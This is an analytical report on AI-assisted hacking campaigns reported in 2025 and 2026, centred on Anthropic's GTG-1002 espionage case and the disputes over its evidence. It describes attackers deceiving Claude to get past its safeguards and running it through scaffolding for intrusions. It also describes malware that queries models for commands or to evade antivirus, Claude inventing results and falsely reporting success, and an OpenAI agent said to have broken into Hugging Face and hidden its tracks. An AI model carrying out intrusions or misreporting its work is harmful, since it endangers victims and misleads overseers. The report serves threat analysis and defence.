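# AI-Assisted Hacking Campaigns Reported in 2025 and Whether Current AI Models Do Serious Harm

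## Network intrusions, coding agents and the claim in dispute

In 2025, AI companies began to report that hackers had used their language models to carry out parts of real break-ins, whereas earlier hackers had mostly asked for advice. The two best-known accounts come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the model Claude. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) reports that a criminal used Claude to steal data and extort money in an operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies, with roughly 30 targets.

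When the hacking campaigns were reported in 2025, many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause large-scale damage, thought that existing models were not catastrophically dangerous. Whether the reports contradict that view depends partly on what the hackers did and partly on exactly what the view claims. Explaining both requires some terms from computer security.

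### How an intrusion runs

Alder Freight is an invented company with 400 employees and a database of customers. An intruder who wants the database begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of Alder's computers can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works at the company. The next step is first access, for which the intruder may trick a clerk into typing a password on a fake login page, buy a stolen password, or use an unrepaired flaw in one of Alder's servers.

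A clerk's account gives access to the delivery schedule but not the customer database, so the intruder explores the network, gathers more passwords and moves from one machine to the next until they find an account with wider access. Security specialists call this lateral movement. The next stage is collection, in which the intruder searches the systems they can now reach for anything valuable. Exfiltration follows, in which they transfer the data to a computer outside Alder's control. A spy would stop there and hope nobody noticed, but a criminal might threaten to publish the contracts unless Alder pays, or lock the dispatch system so that the lorries stay in the yard.

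MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a catalogue of common terms that defenders use to describe attacks, divides the same course into 14 stages, from reconnaissance to "impact". The extra stages mostly cover parallel work, such as preparing tools, keeping a way back in and hiding from security software. An intrusion campaign is a planned series of break-ins by the same actor for one purpose, for example against Alder and 29 of its competitors.

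Much of this work is dull, and AI might take it over. An attacker has to read the output of each scan, decide what it means, try the next step and keep notes on which password opens which machine. A campaign against 30 companies requires doing this 30 times. Because an intrusion happens in stages, attackers can also target a company without breaking in. In the November case, Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only "a handful" of the roughly 30 targets.

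### Flaws and traces

The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself, so a habit of sharing passwords at Alder would count. In the dispute over AI, the word nearly always means only a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of the flaw.

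A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and even a careful company is exposed. Most intruders do not use one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes some previously unknown flaws, but most of the attacks in it used familiar methods: stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails.

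Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an intrusion that other people can search for, such as the internet address an attack came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. If Alder publishes the address, a competitor can search its own records for it. Investigators also use these traces to reconstruct an incident and to compare the attackers' methods with those of known groups, as Kuehn (2023) describes. These indicators are one of the few ways outsiders can check an account of an attack.

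### What "state-sponsored" asserts

Attribution means identifying who is responsible for an attack, and Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, distinguishes three kinds. Technical attribution traces an operation to its source by examining the malicious software, the infrastructure and the pattern of work. Political attribution is a public accusation by a government. Legal attribution makes a state responsible under international law, which generally requires that the hackers are part of the state, exercise authority granted by its law, or act under its instructions, direction or control. An AI company that names a government in a report is making a technical attribution. It may be right, but it is not an accusation by a state, and no court has weighed the evidence. Outsiders often cannot assess the technical evidence, because publishing it can expose intelligence sources.

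"State-sponsored" means that a government backs the hackers, for instance by paying or directing them. "State-linked" and "state-nexus" mean only that there is some connection, which can be weak. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, proposed a spectrum of state responsibility that includes attacks a government merely ignores or encourages as well as attacks it supports or conducts. According to Chatham House, Russia's hackers include military intelligence units, criminal syndicates and loosely organised activists, and many change roles over time. One group in Anthropic's 2026 collection is hard to classify. Its members scouted foreign government networks and gathered material that matched state intelligence priorities, but two were undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, which does not imply that a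 state ordered it.

Analysts therefore grade their confidence in an attribution. The security company Sophos uses "high confidence" to mean consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources with few gaps, though such a judgment can still be wrong. "Moderate" means credible and plausible but insufficiently corroborated. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes that neither grade corresponds to a court's standard of proof. The wording of an attribution therefore matters. In November 2025 Anthropic attributed its espionage case to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", but in September 2026 it called the case "a suspected state-sponsored campaign".

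### What a coding agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot returns text. If Alder's intruder pastes in a scan result and asks what it means, the chatbot explains it and perhaps suggests a command. The intruder still has to run the command, read the output and ask the next question.

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that can act on a computer. The user states a goal, the model writes a command or some code, the program runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which uses it to write the next command. This continues until the model reaches the goal, gets stuck or needs the user's approval. Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, which programmers use for jobs like finding and fixing bugs. Both of the 2025 cases involved Claude Code.

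An agent can do more when its user connects it to outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under this open standard, a browser, a database or a network scanner appears to the model as a list of actions it may request. The model writes a request, the tool performs the action, and the result returns to the model. The attackers in the November case used MCP to link Claude Code to security-testing programs, mostly free to download. They wrote little malicious software of their own and put their effort into the surrounding program, often called scaffolding, which divided the work among several copies of the agent and tracked progress over days.

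Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that 80% of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking activity had misused Claude Code. Use of an agent alone is therefore a poor indicator of how dangerous an attacker is. A better indicator is the AI's autonomy, meaning the share and kind of steps and decisions in an operation that it takes without a human.

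### What a developer can see

Nearly everything public about these cases comes from threat reports, in which a company describes malicious activity it has observed. Anthropic's August 2025 report is typical. It describes each stage of the extortion case and Claude's part in it, and lists the company's response: banned accounts, new detection methods, and indicators shared with partners. The ransom notes and instruction files in the report are labeled "simulated", so readers see only reconstructions of the attacker's material.

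A developer's evidence comes from the traffic through its own service. If Alder's intruder had used Claude Code, Anthropic could have seen the intruder's instructions, the model's commands and their output, and how fast the work went. It could not have seen what the intruder did by hand or with another company's model, or whether Alder paid. Anthropic acknowledges in its November report that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". This limit matters because attackers mix their tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

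The logs can also be inaccurate about the activity they do cover. During the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so somebody has to check whether a success recorded in the log was a real break-in. The logs can also point to the wrong person. Some of the hackers in the September 2026 collection ran Claude on access keys stolen from paying customers, so their activity appeared under the customers' names.

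In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Schneier (2025) predicted in June 2025 that developers would soon lose even this partial view, because within a year attackers would run models on their own machines, where no developer can monitor them. Not all attackers have done so, since hackers were stealing keys to Claude in 2026. But those who have made the move do not appear in the developers' logs.

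Google also learns about attacks by investigating break-ins for clients and collecting malicious software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a zero-day exploit that the group believes criminals developed with an AI model, though probably not Google's own. Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. They had high confidence in this inference.

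None of these reports can show how common such attacks are. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, and Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because they had enough detail on each to classify it.

The main reports appeared in this order:

- **August 2025:** Anthropic describes the criminal who used Claude Code for data theft and extortion.
- **November 2025:** Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) presents malicious software that queries a language model while it runs, and Anthropic publishes the espionage case, in which it estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.
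- **May 2026:** Google Threat Intelligence Group reports the zero-day exploit, the first of its kind that it has identified.
- **June 2026:** Guru and colleagues sort a year of banned accounts by the stages of attack for which they used Claude.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic describes spies, criminal groups and a lone political activist who all ran campaigns with AI agents.

### Three claims that sound alike

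Readers of the 2025 reports can reach opposite conclusions about whether current AI models are safe. Some may conclude that they are not, because an AI did most of the work in an espionage operation. Others may point out that hackers stole data, as they had for decades, and nothing catastrophic happened. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims, any of which a person might express by saying that today's models are not dangerous.

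The boldest claim is that current models do no harm. Anyone who makes it must reject all of the reports. The criminal in the August 2025 case took health and financial records and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In a case from the 2026 collection, hackers who used AI throughout their operations copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

A more careful claim is that models give attackers only modest help. Testing it requires an estimate of uplift, the difference between what an attacker achieves with the model and what the same attacker would achieve with the next best means. The developers' own statements differ. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that hackers and scammers mostly fitted AI into their existing ways of working. Anthropic wrote a month later that agents could now do the work of "entire teams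 of experienced hackers". Logs of what attackers did with a model cannot settle this alone, because estimating uplift also requires knowing how the same attackers would have fared without it.

The remaining claim, and the one safety researchers usually make, is that current models are not catastrophically dangerous, meaning that they do not enable damage on the scale that laws and company safety frameworks define in deaths or money. This claim is called the judgment of present harmlessness here, but it allows for a great deal of ordinary harm, including the thefts and extortion of 2025. The reports do remove one reason for thinking catastrophe remote, which was that AI could not operate inside a live network. Even so, more autonomy does not automatically mean more damage. Anthropic treats the two as "separate axes" and notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious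 break-ins in its 2026 collection.

The judgment also needs a date, because one made in November 2025 covers only the models of that autumn. Threat reports also lag behind the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period to August 2026, so even its latest cases show what attackers did with weaker ones.

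## The espionage campaign of September 2025 and the doubts about the report

Anthropic calls the hackers behind the campaign GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for attackers it has caught abusing AI. Nearly everything public about the group comes from Anthropic: a 13-page report and a shorter summary on 13 November 2025, press interviews, sworn testimony to the US Congress that December, and two analyses in 2026. Security researchers began criticizing the report within a day, mainly because it gave them nothing they could check for themselves. Anthropic has not answered that objection, though it has since answered several others.

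### Detection and targets

In mid-September 2025 an automated monitoring system at Anthropic flagged suspicious use of Claude, and human investigators took over. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the official transcript of the December hearing, has the best account of this step. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. The attacks Anthropic knows of therefore began around the start of September at the earliest.

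Over the next ten days the investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and contacted the authorities. They used Claude to help sift the logs.

Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, but named none of them. In written testimony, Graham described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies", which does not show whether any American organisation lost data. At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner nevertheless spoke of an attack on the United States.

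Other retellings were also less precise than the original report. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens with the claim that at least 30 organisations were breached, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins. A Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a campaign against Anthropic itself, and Graham had to explain to another congressman that nobody had infiltrated the company.

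### The framework around Claude Code

Once an operator had entered a target, the attackers' scaffolding, which Anthropic calls a framework, broke the attack into small jobs for the copies of Claude, such as scanning a network, testing a password or extracting records from a database. Ordinary code moved each attack from one stage to the next and combined results from many sessions. Because the system kept separate records for each target, several intrusions could run at once. The attackers also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

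Claude used ready-made tools, including network scanners, password crackers and programs for probing databases. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that humans did it. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work appears to exclude this preparation.

### Six phases and the approvals between them

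The report divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, an operator chose a target and Claude did almost nothing. Claude then carried out reconnaissance with little human guidance, often on several targets in parallel. It catalogued each target's systems, examined how they checked logins and noted possible weaknesses. In one successful intrusion, it also mapped the internal network and identified the databases worth reaching.

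In the third phase, Claude looked for a usable flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code. It then wrote up its findings for an operator, who decided whether to go ahead. In an example from the report, this phase took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes.

Once the operator had approved, Claude collected passwords and keys from the systems it had entered, tried them on other systems and worked out which systems each one opened. Operators reviewed the stolen credentials and decided whether Claude could use them on particularly sensitive systems.

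Claude had the most freedom during data collection, the fifth phase. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted records and ranked the material by its value to an intelligence service. In another example from the report, Claude spent two to six hours on this kind of work, including creating an account that the attackers could use to get back in. The operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to take.

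The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept structured notes on every system, password and stolen file, so that one operator could continue another's work. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If it did, banning the accounts may not have ended every intrusion.

Operators therefore had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data. Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Klein's description suggests closer supervision. He said Claude returned its list of a target's systems and did not begin testing those systems until a human had reviewed the list. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram at which a human checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work.

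Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. According to Graham, it also sometimes reported success when it had failed. The attackers therefore had to verify every result, which used up some of the time that automation had saved. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

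### Corrections and sworn testimony

Within a day, on 14 November, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had put the speed of the attack at thousands of requests per second. The new wording, "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", is closer to that of the full report. The first figure was too high by a factor of several hundred or more. The error matters because Anthropic treats speed as proof that the AI was working on its own. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, but a few dozen ordinary coding agents running side by side could reach it.

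The two documents also differed in how certain they were about who was responsible. The report stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group had conducted the operation, while the summary presented this as an assessment made "with high confidence". The summary's wording is more careful because it makes clear that the attribution is a judgment.

On 26 November three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic to testify. Their announcement, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous" in its headline. Graham testified under oath on 17 December and gave several facts missing from the report, including how Anthropic detected the campaign and some of its reasons for blaming China. He also told the committee that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques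 and had still needed a human at various decision points. He gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Klein had offered a similar figure a month earlier, and neither explained how the company had arrived at it.

The hearing did not independently check Anthropic's account. All four witnesses came from private companies, and the members who asked about the case assumed the account was accurate. When Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents, Graham did not know.

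### The missing indicators

The most common complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it held no "actionable intelligence". In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Beaumont suggested that Anthropic had withheld the indicators to avoid being called out over how minor the attack was. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

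In an essay quoted by the technology news site The Stack, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn pointed out that Anthropic's report left out almost everything a threat report usually contains: internet addresses, fingerprints of malicious files, the tools the attackers used and advice for defenders. The report named categories of tools but no individual tool, and it did not explain how a company could recognise an AI agent in its network.

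Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Graham repeated under oath that the company had shared them with partners, including rival AI developers. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic left defenders helpless, at least for those who received the indicators, but a hospital or mid-sized manufacturer outside these arrangements got no indicators to search for.

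Private sharing is a weaker answer to the doubt about evidence. It makes outright invention unlikely, since competitors could have contradicted a false account of what they had received. But Anthropic has not named the recipients, and a company that received a list of addresses has not necessarily confirmed that they belonged to Chinese spies or that a break-in succeeded.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wanted to see prompts, code samples and examples of failure. CyberScoop quotes her as writing that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often humans had stepped in or how reliable Claude's output had been. A list of internet addresses would not have answered these questions, and Anthropic's later disclosures have answered them only in part.

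### Old techniques and few successes

Beaumont also objected that the attackers had used off-the-shelf methods that existing security products can detect, so the effect on defenders should be close to zero. Anthropic agrees that the methods were off-the-shelf. Its report describes a reliance on common tools, and Graham conceded that the methods were not new.

The second half does not follow, because many organisations fail to stop attacks that they could detect. Daniel Card, another of the report's critics, complained that most organisations cannot enforce decent passwords or repair the servers they know about, and that attackers still wreck them with simple scripts. Michael Coates, a former security executive at Twitter who testified alongside Graham, told Congress that many major breaches happened because organisations were too slow to repair known flaws. If a shortage of human labour has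 limited how many of these weaknesses attackers exploit, automating old techniques matters. The report does not show how large that effect was. It also does not mention whether any victim had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic's warning, which would have tested Beaumont's claim directly.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude could have done what Anthropic described. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, he asks why models would give attackers 90% of what they want while everyone else has to deal with flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. Tentler partly misreads the figure. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, not that this share of the work succeeded, and its report also describes the hallucinations he complains about.

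Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggested that such a system was possible. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 that used a public OpenAI model to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. That same year, an AI tool from the startup XBOW topped leaderboards run by companies that pay for reports of software flaws. These examples make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's account as technically far-fetched, though they don't prove that GTG-1002 did what Anthropic described.

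A few successes can be enough in espionage, although a critic can reasonably ask what the attackers gained from so much automation when most of their attempts failed. Anthropic reported that they gained access to major technology corporations and government agencies, and one such intrusion might justify the whole effort. Anthropic's count of "a handful" also includes only the successes it could confirm, in a campaign that it interrupted.

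Nobody outside the group can say how a skilled human team would have done with the same 30 targets and the same few weeks. It might have broken into two of them or into ten. Without that comparison, the success rate supports neither the company's alarm nor the critics' lack of concern.

### A company with a stake in the story

Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate away open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The Stack, which reported LeCun's remarks, also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had claimed that one of the company's models could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The security researcher Sean Heelan had then pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the vulnerability and the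 fix.

Anthropic does have a conflict of interest. The November report ends by advising security teams to use AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI. Graham cited the case in Congress to argue for limits on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy the company already favoured. Anthropic also has a less obvious incentive to present the attackers as sophisticated, because that makes it more excusable that they used Claude for up to two weeks before the company noticed. When Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham began by describing a highly resourced and sophisticated effort to get around the company's safeguards.

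However, these incentives favour exaggeration more than invention. A company inventing a story to sell its product would probably not write that the product had helped spies break into government agencies and had given those spies false results. Fabrication would also have required false testimony under oath. Anthropic's later statements mostly toned the story down. The company lowered the attack speed it had reported, and Graham volunteered that the techniques were old. LeCun was not a neutral judge either, since Meta competes with Anthropic.

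The report's superlatives ("highly sophisticated", "fundamental shift" and "unprecedented") therefore deserve the most suspicion. Commercial interest would be most likely to lead to exaggeration there, and the facts in the report don't depend on these words.

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, has pointed out that too much suspicion can discourage disclosure. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, quotes his warning that companies will stop publishing such cases unless somebody rewards or requires it. Agranovich was writing about a later Anthropic report, but the concern applies equally here, because the public would not have heard of GTG-1002 if Anthropic had quietly banned the accounts.

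### Who was behind it

The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, noted that the November report did not explain how Anthropic had identified the hackers. Klein and Graham later gave several reasons for the identification. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from about nine to six, took lunch breaks, and did not work at weekends or on a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not reveal all the evidence.

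The office hours and holidays suggest salaried people in China, but they fit a private contractor as well as a ministry, and a careful impostor could imitate them. The choice of targets suggests an intelligence motive but, as with the Hunan undergraduates, not necessarily a state's orders. The overlap with known groups is potentially the strongest evidence, but outsiders cannot examine it.

Some experts found the choice of tool odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers would do better to build something in-house than to use an American service that was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted publicity, to send Washington a message. A well-known security commentator who goes by "the Grugq" asked why hackers from a country doing so well in AI would need Anthropic.

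Graham answered that the attackers used the best technology available, and that US limits on chip sales had kept Chinese models behind. This answer also supports Anthropic's preferred policy. The attackers' behaviour is better evidence, because Graham said they routed their traffic through a private network built to hide them, which people who want publicity do not usually do. Anthropic's 2026 cases weaken the objection further, since Russian-linked spies and the Hunan group also used Claude despite the risk of detection.

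In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, dismissed the accusation as groundless and said that China opposes hacking. He did not address any of Anthropic's evidence, most of which was not yet public. Governments deny espionage whether or not they are responsible, so the denial is very weak evidence either way.

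Anthropic did not explain why it called the campaign only "suspected" to be state-sponsored in its September 2026 report. The change may reflect new doubts, or it may reflect a more cautious house style, since the same report uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general.

### What a developer's own records can carry

The dispute is largely about how much a company can prove from its own logs. The company can observe some facts directly. If the logs contain orders to search a government agency's database and the commands Claude wrote to do it, they show that the attackers tried, even without a victim's testimony. The logs are also the best available evidence of how the work was split between the humans and Claude, because a victim sees only the traffic that reaches its network and usually cannot tell whether a human or a model produced it.

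In October 2025 the security company Volexity reported on a group, believed to be linked to China, that it had studied from the outside. Volexity published the kind of indicators that Anthropic withheld, but it had to infer the use of AI from circumstantial signs, such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaigns. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic had direct evidence of the AI use but made nothing public about the victims.

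Other conclusions depend on inference. Anthropic argues that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The high rate of requests shows that software was sending them, but not how many of the decisions came from Claude and how many from the framework's conventional code, which moved each attack from stage to stage. A reader would need samples of the exchanges, which Easterly asked for, to tell the two apart. Anthropic also reports that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, and concludes that it was analysing stolen material instead of writing explanations for a person. That conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

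The logs are weakest as evidence of what happened on the victims' systems. Because Claude sometimes reported false successes, it matters that Anthropic counted only intrusions that its investigation had "validated". The company has not explained how it validated them. Investigators might have recognised genuine internal records in the data that passed through Claude, or the victims might have confirmed the theft when Anthropic contacted them. Confirmation from the victims would be much stronger evidence, because they have no stake in Anthropic's account.

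The logs give even less direct evidence of who the attackers were. An account has a payment method, an internet address and a pattern of use, and a careful spy can disguise all of these. To link the attackers to a state, Anthropic had to compare its findings with what other investigators know about Chinese groups, so its attribution can be no more reliable than that knowledge.

### What the 2026 analyses added

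The June 2026 study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, 100. Anthropic designed the score and based it partly on its own estimate of how much the model contributed to the harm, so the result is not independent confirmation.

A version of the study on Anthropic's main website describes an intrusion in which Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server, reached the victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys there and used them to move further. It adjusted its approach when it met unexpected software. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of proprietary records, along with documents describing the victim's internal systems. According to the study, the group also compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The list of targets from November did not mention critical infrastructure.

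These details make the account easier to disprove if a victim ever comes forward. They also clarify the human role. The November report listed downloading the results among Claude's autonomous actions, but according to the June version, a human directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine, which completed the theft. The two accounts may describe different victims, or Claude may have carried out the transfer on a human's order.

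GTG-1002's range of techniques was unremarkable. The group used 30 techniques from the standard catalogue of attacks, against a median of 16 among the accounts in the study, but several attackers whom Anthropic rated low-risk used more. Anthropic thinks the group stood out because it chained the techniques together with an AI agent. The technique count supports Beaumont's description of the methods, but Anthropic's view of the chaining conflicts with the conclusion he drew from it.

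In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several other groups. One case, a Russian espionage campaign, overlaps with an investigation Microsoft published in July, which described the same method of attacking travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. Martin reports that security experts largely applauded the September report, though it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

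The overlap is good evidence that Anthropic's investigators can recognise a real espionage operation from their own logs. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published first, because a company that already has another's findings can fit its own to them. The new indicators and Microsoft's investigation both concern attackers other than GTG-1002. There is now more reason to trust Anthropic's methods than there was in November 2025, but its claims about GTG-1002 still rest on the same private evidence.

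The September report also shows that Anthropic can publish indicators when it chooses to. There may be good reasons to treat GTG-1002 differently, such as protecting victims or sources, but the company's only explanation has been Klein's remark that it did not want to share the indicators with the general public.

### How well each claim stands

In the table below, a claim counts as well supported if Anthropic could observe it directly and has described it consistently since, especially if it doesn't make the company look good. A claim counts as plausible but unchecked if it fits the known facts but depends on evidence outsiders cannot see. This case does not provide enough evidence for the remaining claims, although other cases may. The table contains no claim about the damage to victims because Anthropic has published no estimate of it.

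| Claim | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers used Claude Code in attempts to break into about 30 organisations | Well supported | Anthropic's logs record the attempts directly, and Graham repeated the account under oath |
| Software ran Claude through long stretches of the work, and humans approved the main steps | Well supported | The logs show the pace and the pauses, and the human role weakens the company's own headline |
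| Claude overstated and invented results | Well supported | Anthropic had little reason to make up a fault in its own product |
| A handful of break-ins succeeded, some at government agencies and major technology companies | Plausible but unchecked | Anthropic has named no victim and has not explained how it validated the break-ins |
| AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, equal to a team of ten | Plausible but unchecked | Anthropic has published neither its method nor samples of the logs |
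| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Plausible but unchecked | The strongest evidence is private, and Anthropic's wording has varied |
| This was the first large cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention | Not established | Humans built the framework and made the key decisions, and earlier cases may have gone unreported |
| Less experienced groups could now do the same | Not established by this case | Anthropic describes these attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated |
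| Attackers can use other companies' leading models in the same way | Not established by this case | Anthropic could see only the use of Claude |

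## How much of an attack the AI carries out

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign. This is a claim about autonomy, which depends on the kind of steps and decisions the AI takes without a human as well as on their share. An agent that reads 10,000 lines of scan results has taken far more steps than the operator who types "go ahead", but the operator may have made the only decision that mattered. The cases reported since 2025 range from a program that requests two sets of commands from a model to a system that Google believes carried out a whole attack without human involvement.

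### Automation, speed and aims

Attackers automated their work long before language models existed. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s. In a recent case from Anthropic's September 2026 collection, a French-speaking criminal used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The search tool applied the same rules to every app, so the process involved almost no decisions despite its scale.

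An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found. If Alder Freight has replaced its mail server, a script written to attack the old one fails, but an agent can identify the new server, read up on it and try something else. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a China-linked group that tried to build an agent with Gemini, Google's model, that would observe a target, reason about what to do and act in unpredictable environments.

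Speed is also a poor measure of autonomy. A simple program can test thousands of passwords a minute without any judgment, while an agent may spend an hour working out how a single database is organised.

Autonomy here means working without supervision, as a contractor might on a job the client chose. It does not imply that the AI has aims of its own. In all the campaigns described here, people decided to attack and built or configured the system that carried out the attack.

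In July 2026, by contrast, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Google*, an article for The Hill (Mancini, 2026), describes the break-in as the first case of rogue OpenAI models escaping human prompts and covering their tracks. That incident raises the question of whether developers can control their own systems. The hacking campaigns concern what people can do with systems that follow orders, and they are not evidence that a model wanted to attack anyone.

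### Malware that asks a model for commands

Some malicious programs query a language model while they run. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using one that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program poses as an image generator. While the victim makes pictures, it sends background requests to an openly available language model for commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents into a single folder. PROMPTSTEAL then runs the commands and sends the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

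The model decides very little. APT28 wrote both requests in advance, and PROMPTSTEAL runs the answers without checking them, so the model does not choose a next step based on what the commands found. The attackers could have put the same commands into the program themselves, as malware developers normally do. Using a model may vary the commands, which could make the program harder for security software to recognise.

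Another program, PROMPTFLUX, asks Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. One version contains instructions to do this every hour. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the developer had disabled the self-rewriting function, and that the program could not yet break into a device or network. PROMPTFLUX is therefore better evidence of its developer's aims than of what attackers could do in 2025. A working version could be much more autonomous, because it could keep changing to evade defenders without further help from its developer.

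PROMPTSTEAL also shows why the absence of a human is a poor test of autonomy. It can collect files without an attacker at the keyboard, so by that test alone it would rank above GTG-1002, whose operators had to approve Claude's progress several times.

### A criminal directing an agent

The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report, whom the company labels GTG-2002, used Claude much more extensively. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions listing preferred methods and target priorities. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. During the break-ins, it identified important servers, extracted passwords and advised on gaining wider access. When security software caught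 a malicious tool, Claude suggested ways to disguise it.

After the theft, Claude went on to sort the stolen files, use the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and write a ransom note for each victim. It also drew up "profit plans" with alternatives to a straightforward ransom, such as selling the data or blackmailing people named in it.

Anthropic's accounts of the human role in this case are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, to show how much further GTG-1002 had gone, Anthropic wrote that humans in the earlier case had remained "very much in the loop directing operations".

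Both descriptions could be accurate. Claude may have worked out how to enter a network and what to demand, while the criminal followed along and told it when to start each task. But the change of emphasis shows how loosely even a single company uses the idea, and each description made the latest case sound more novel. The step-by-step account in the August report fits the November wording somewhat better, since it describes Claude's role during the break-ins as support and guidance, though it also gives Claude an unusually large part in decisions about money.

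### An agent working between approvals

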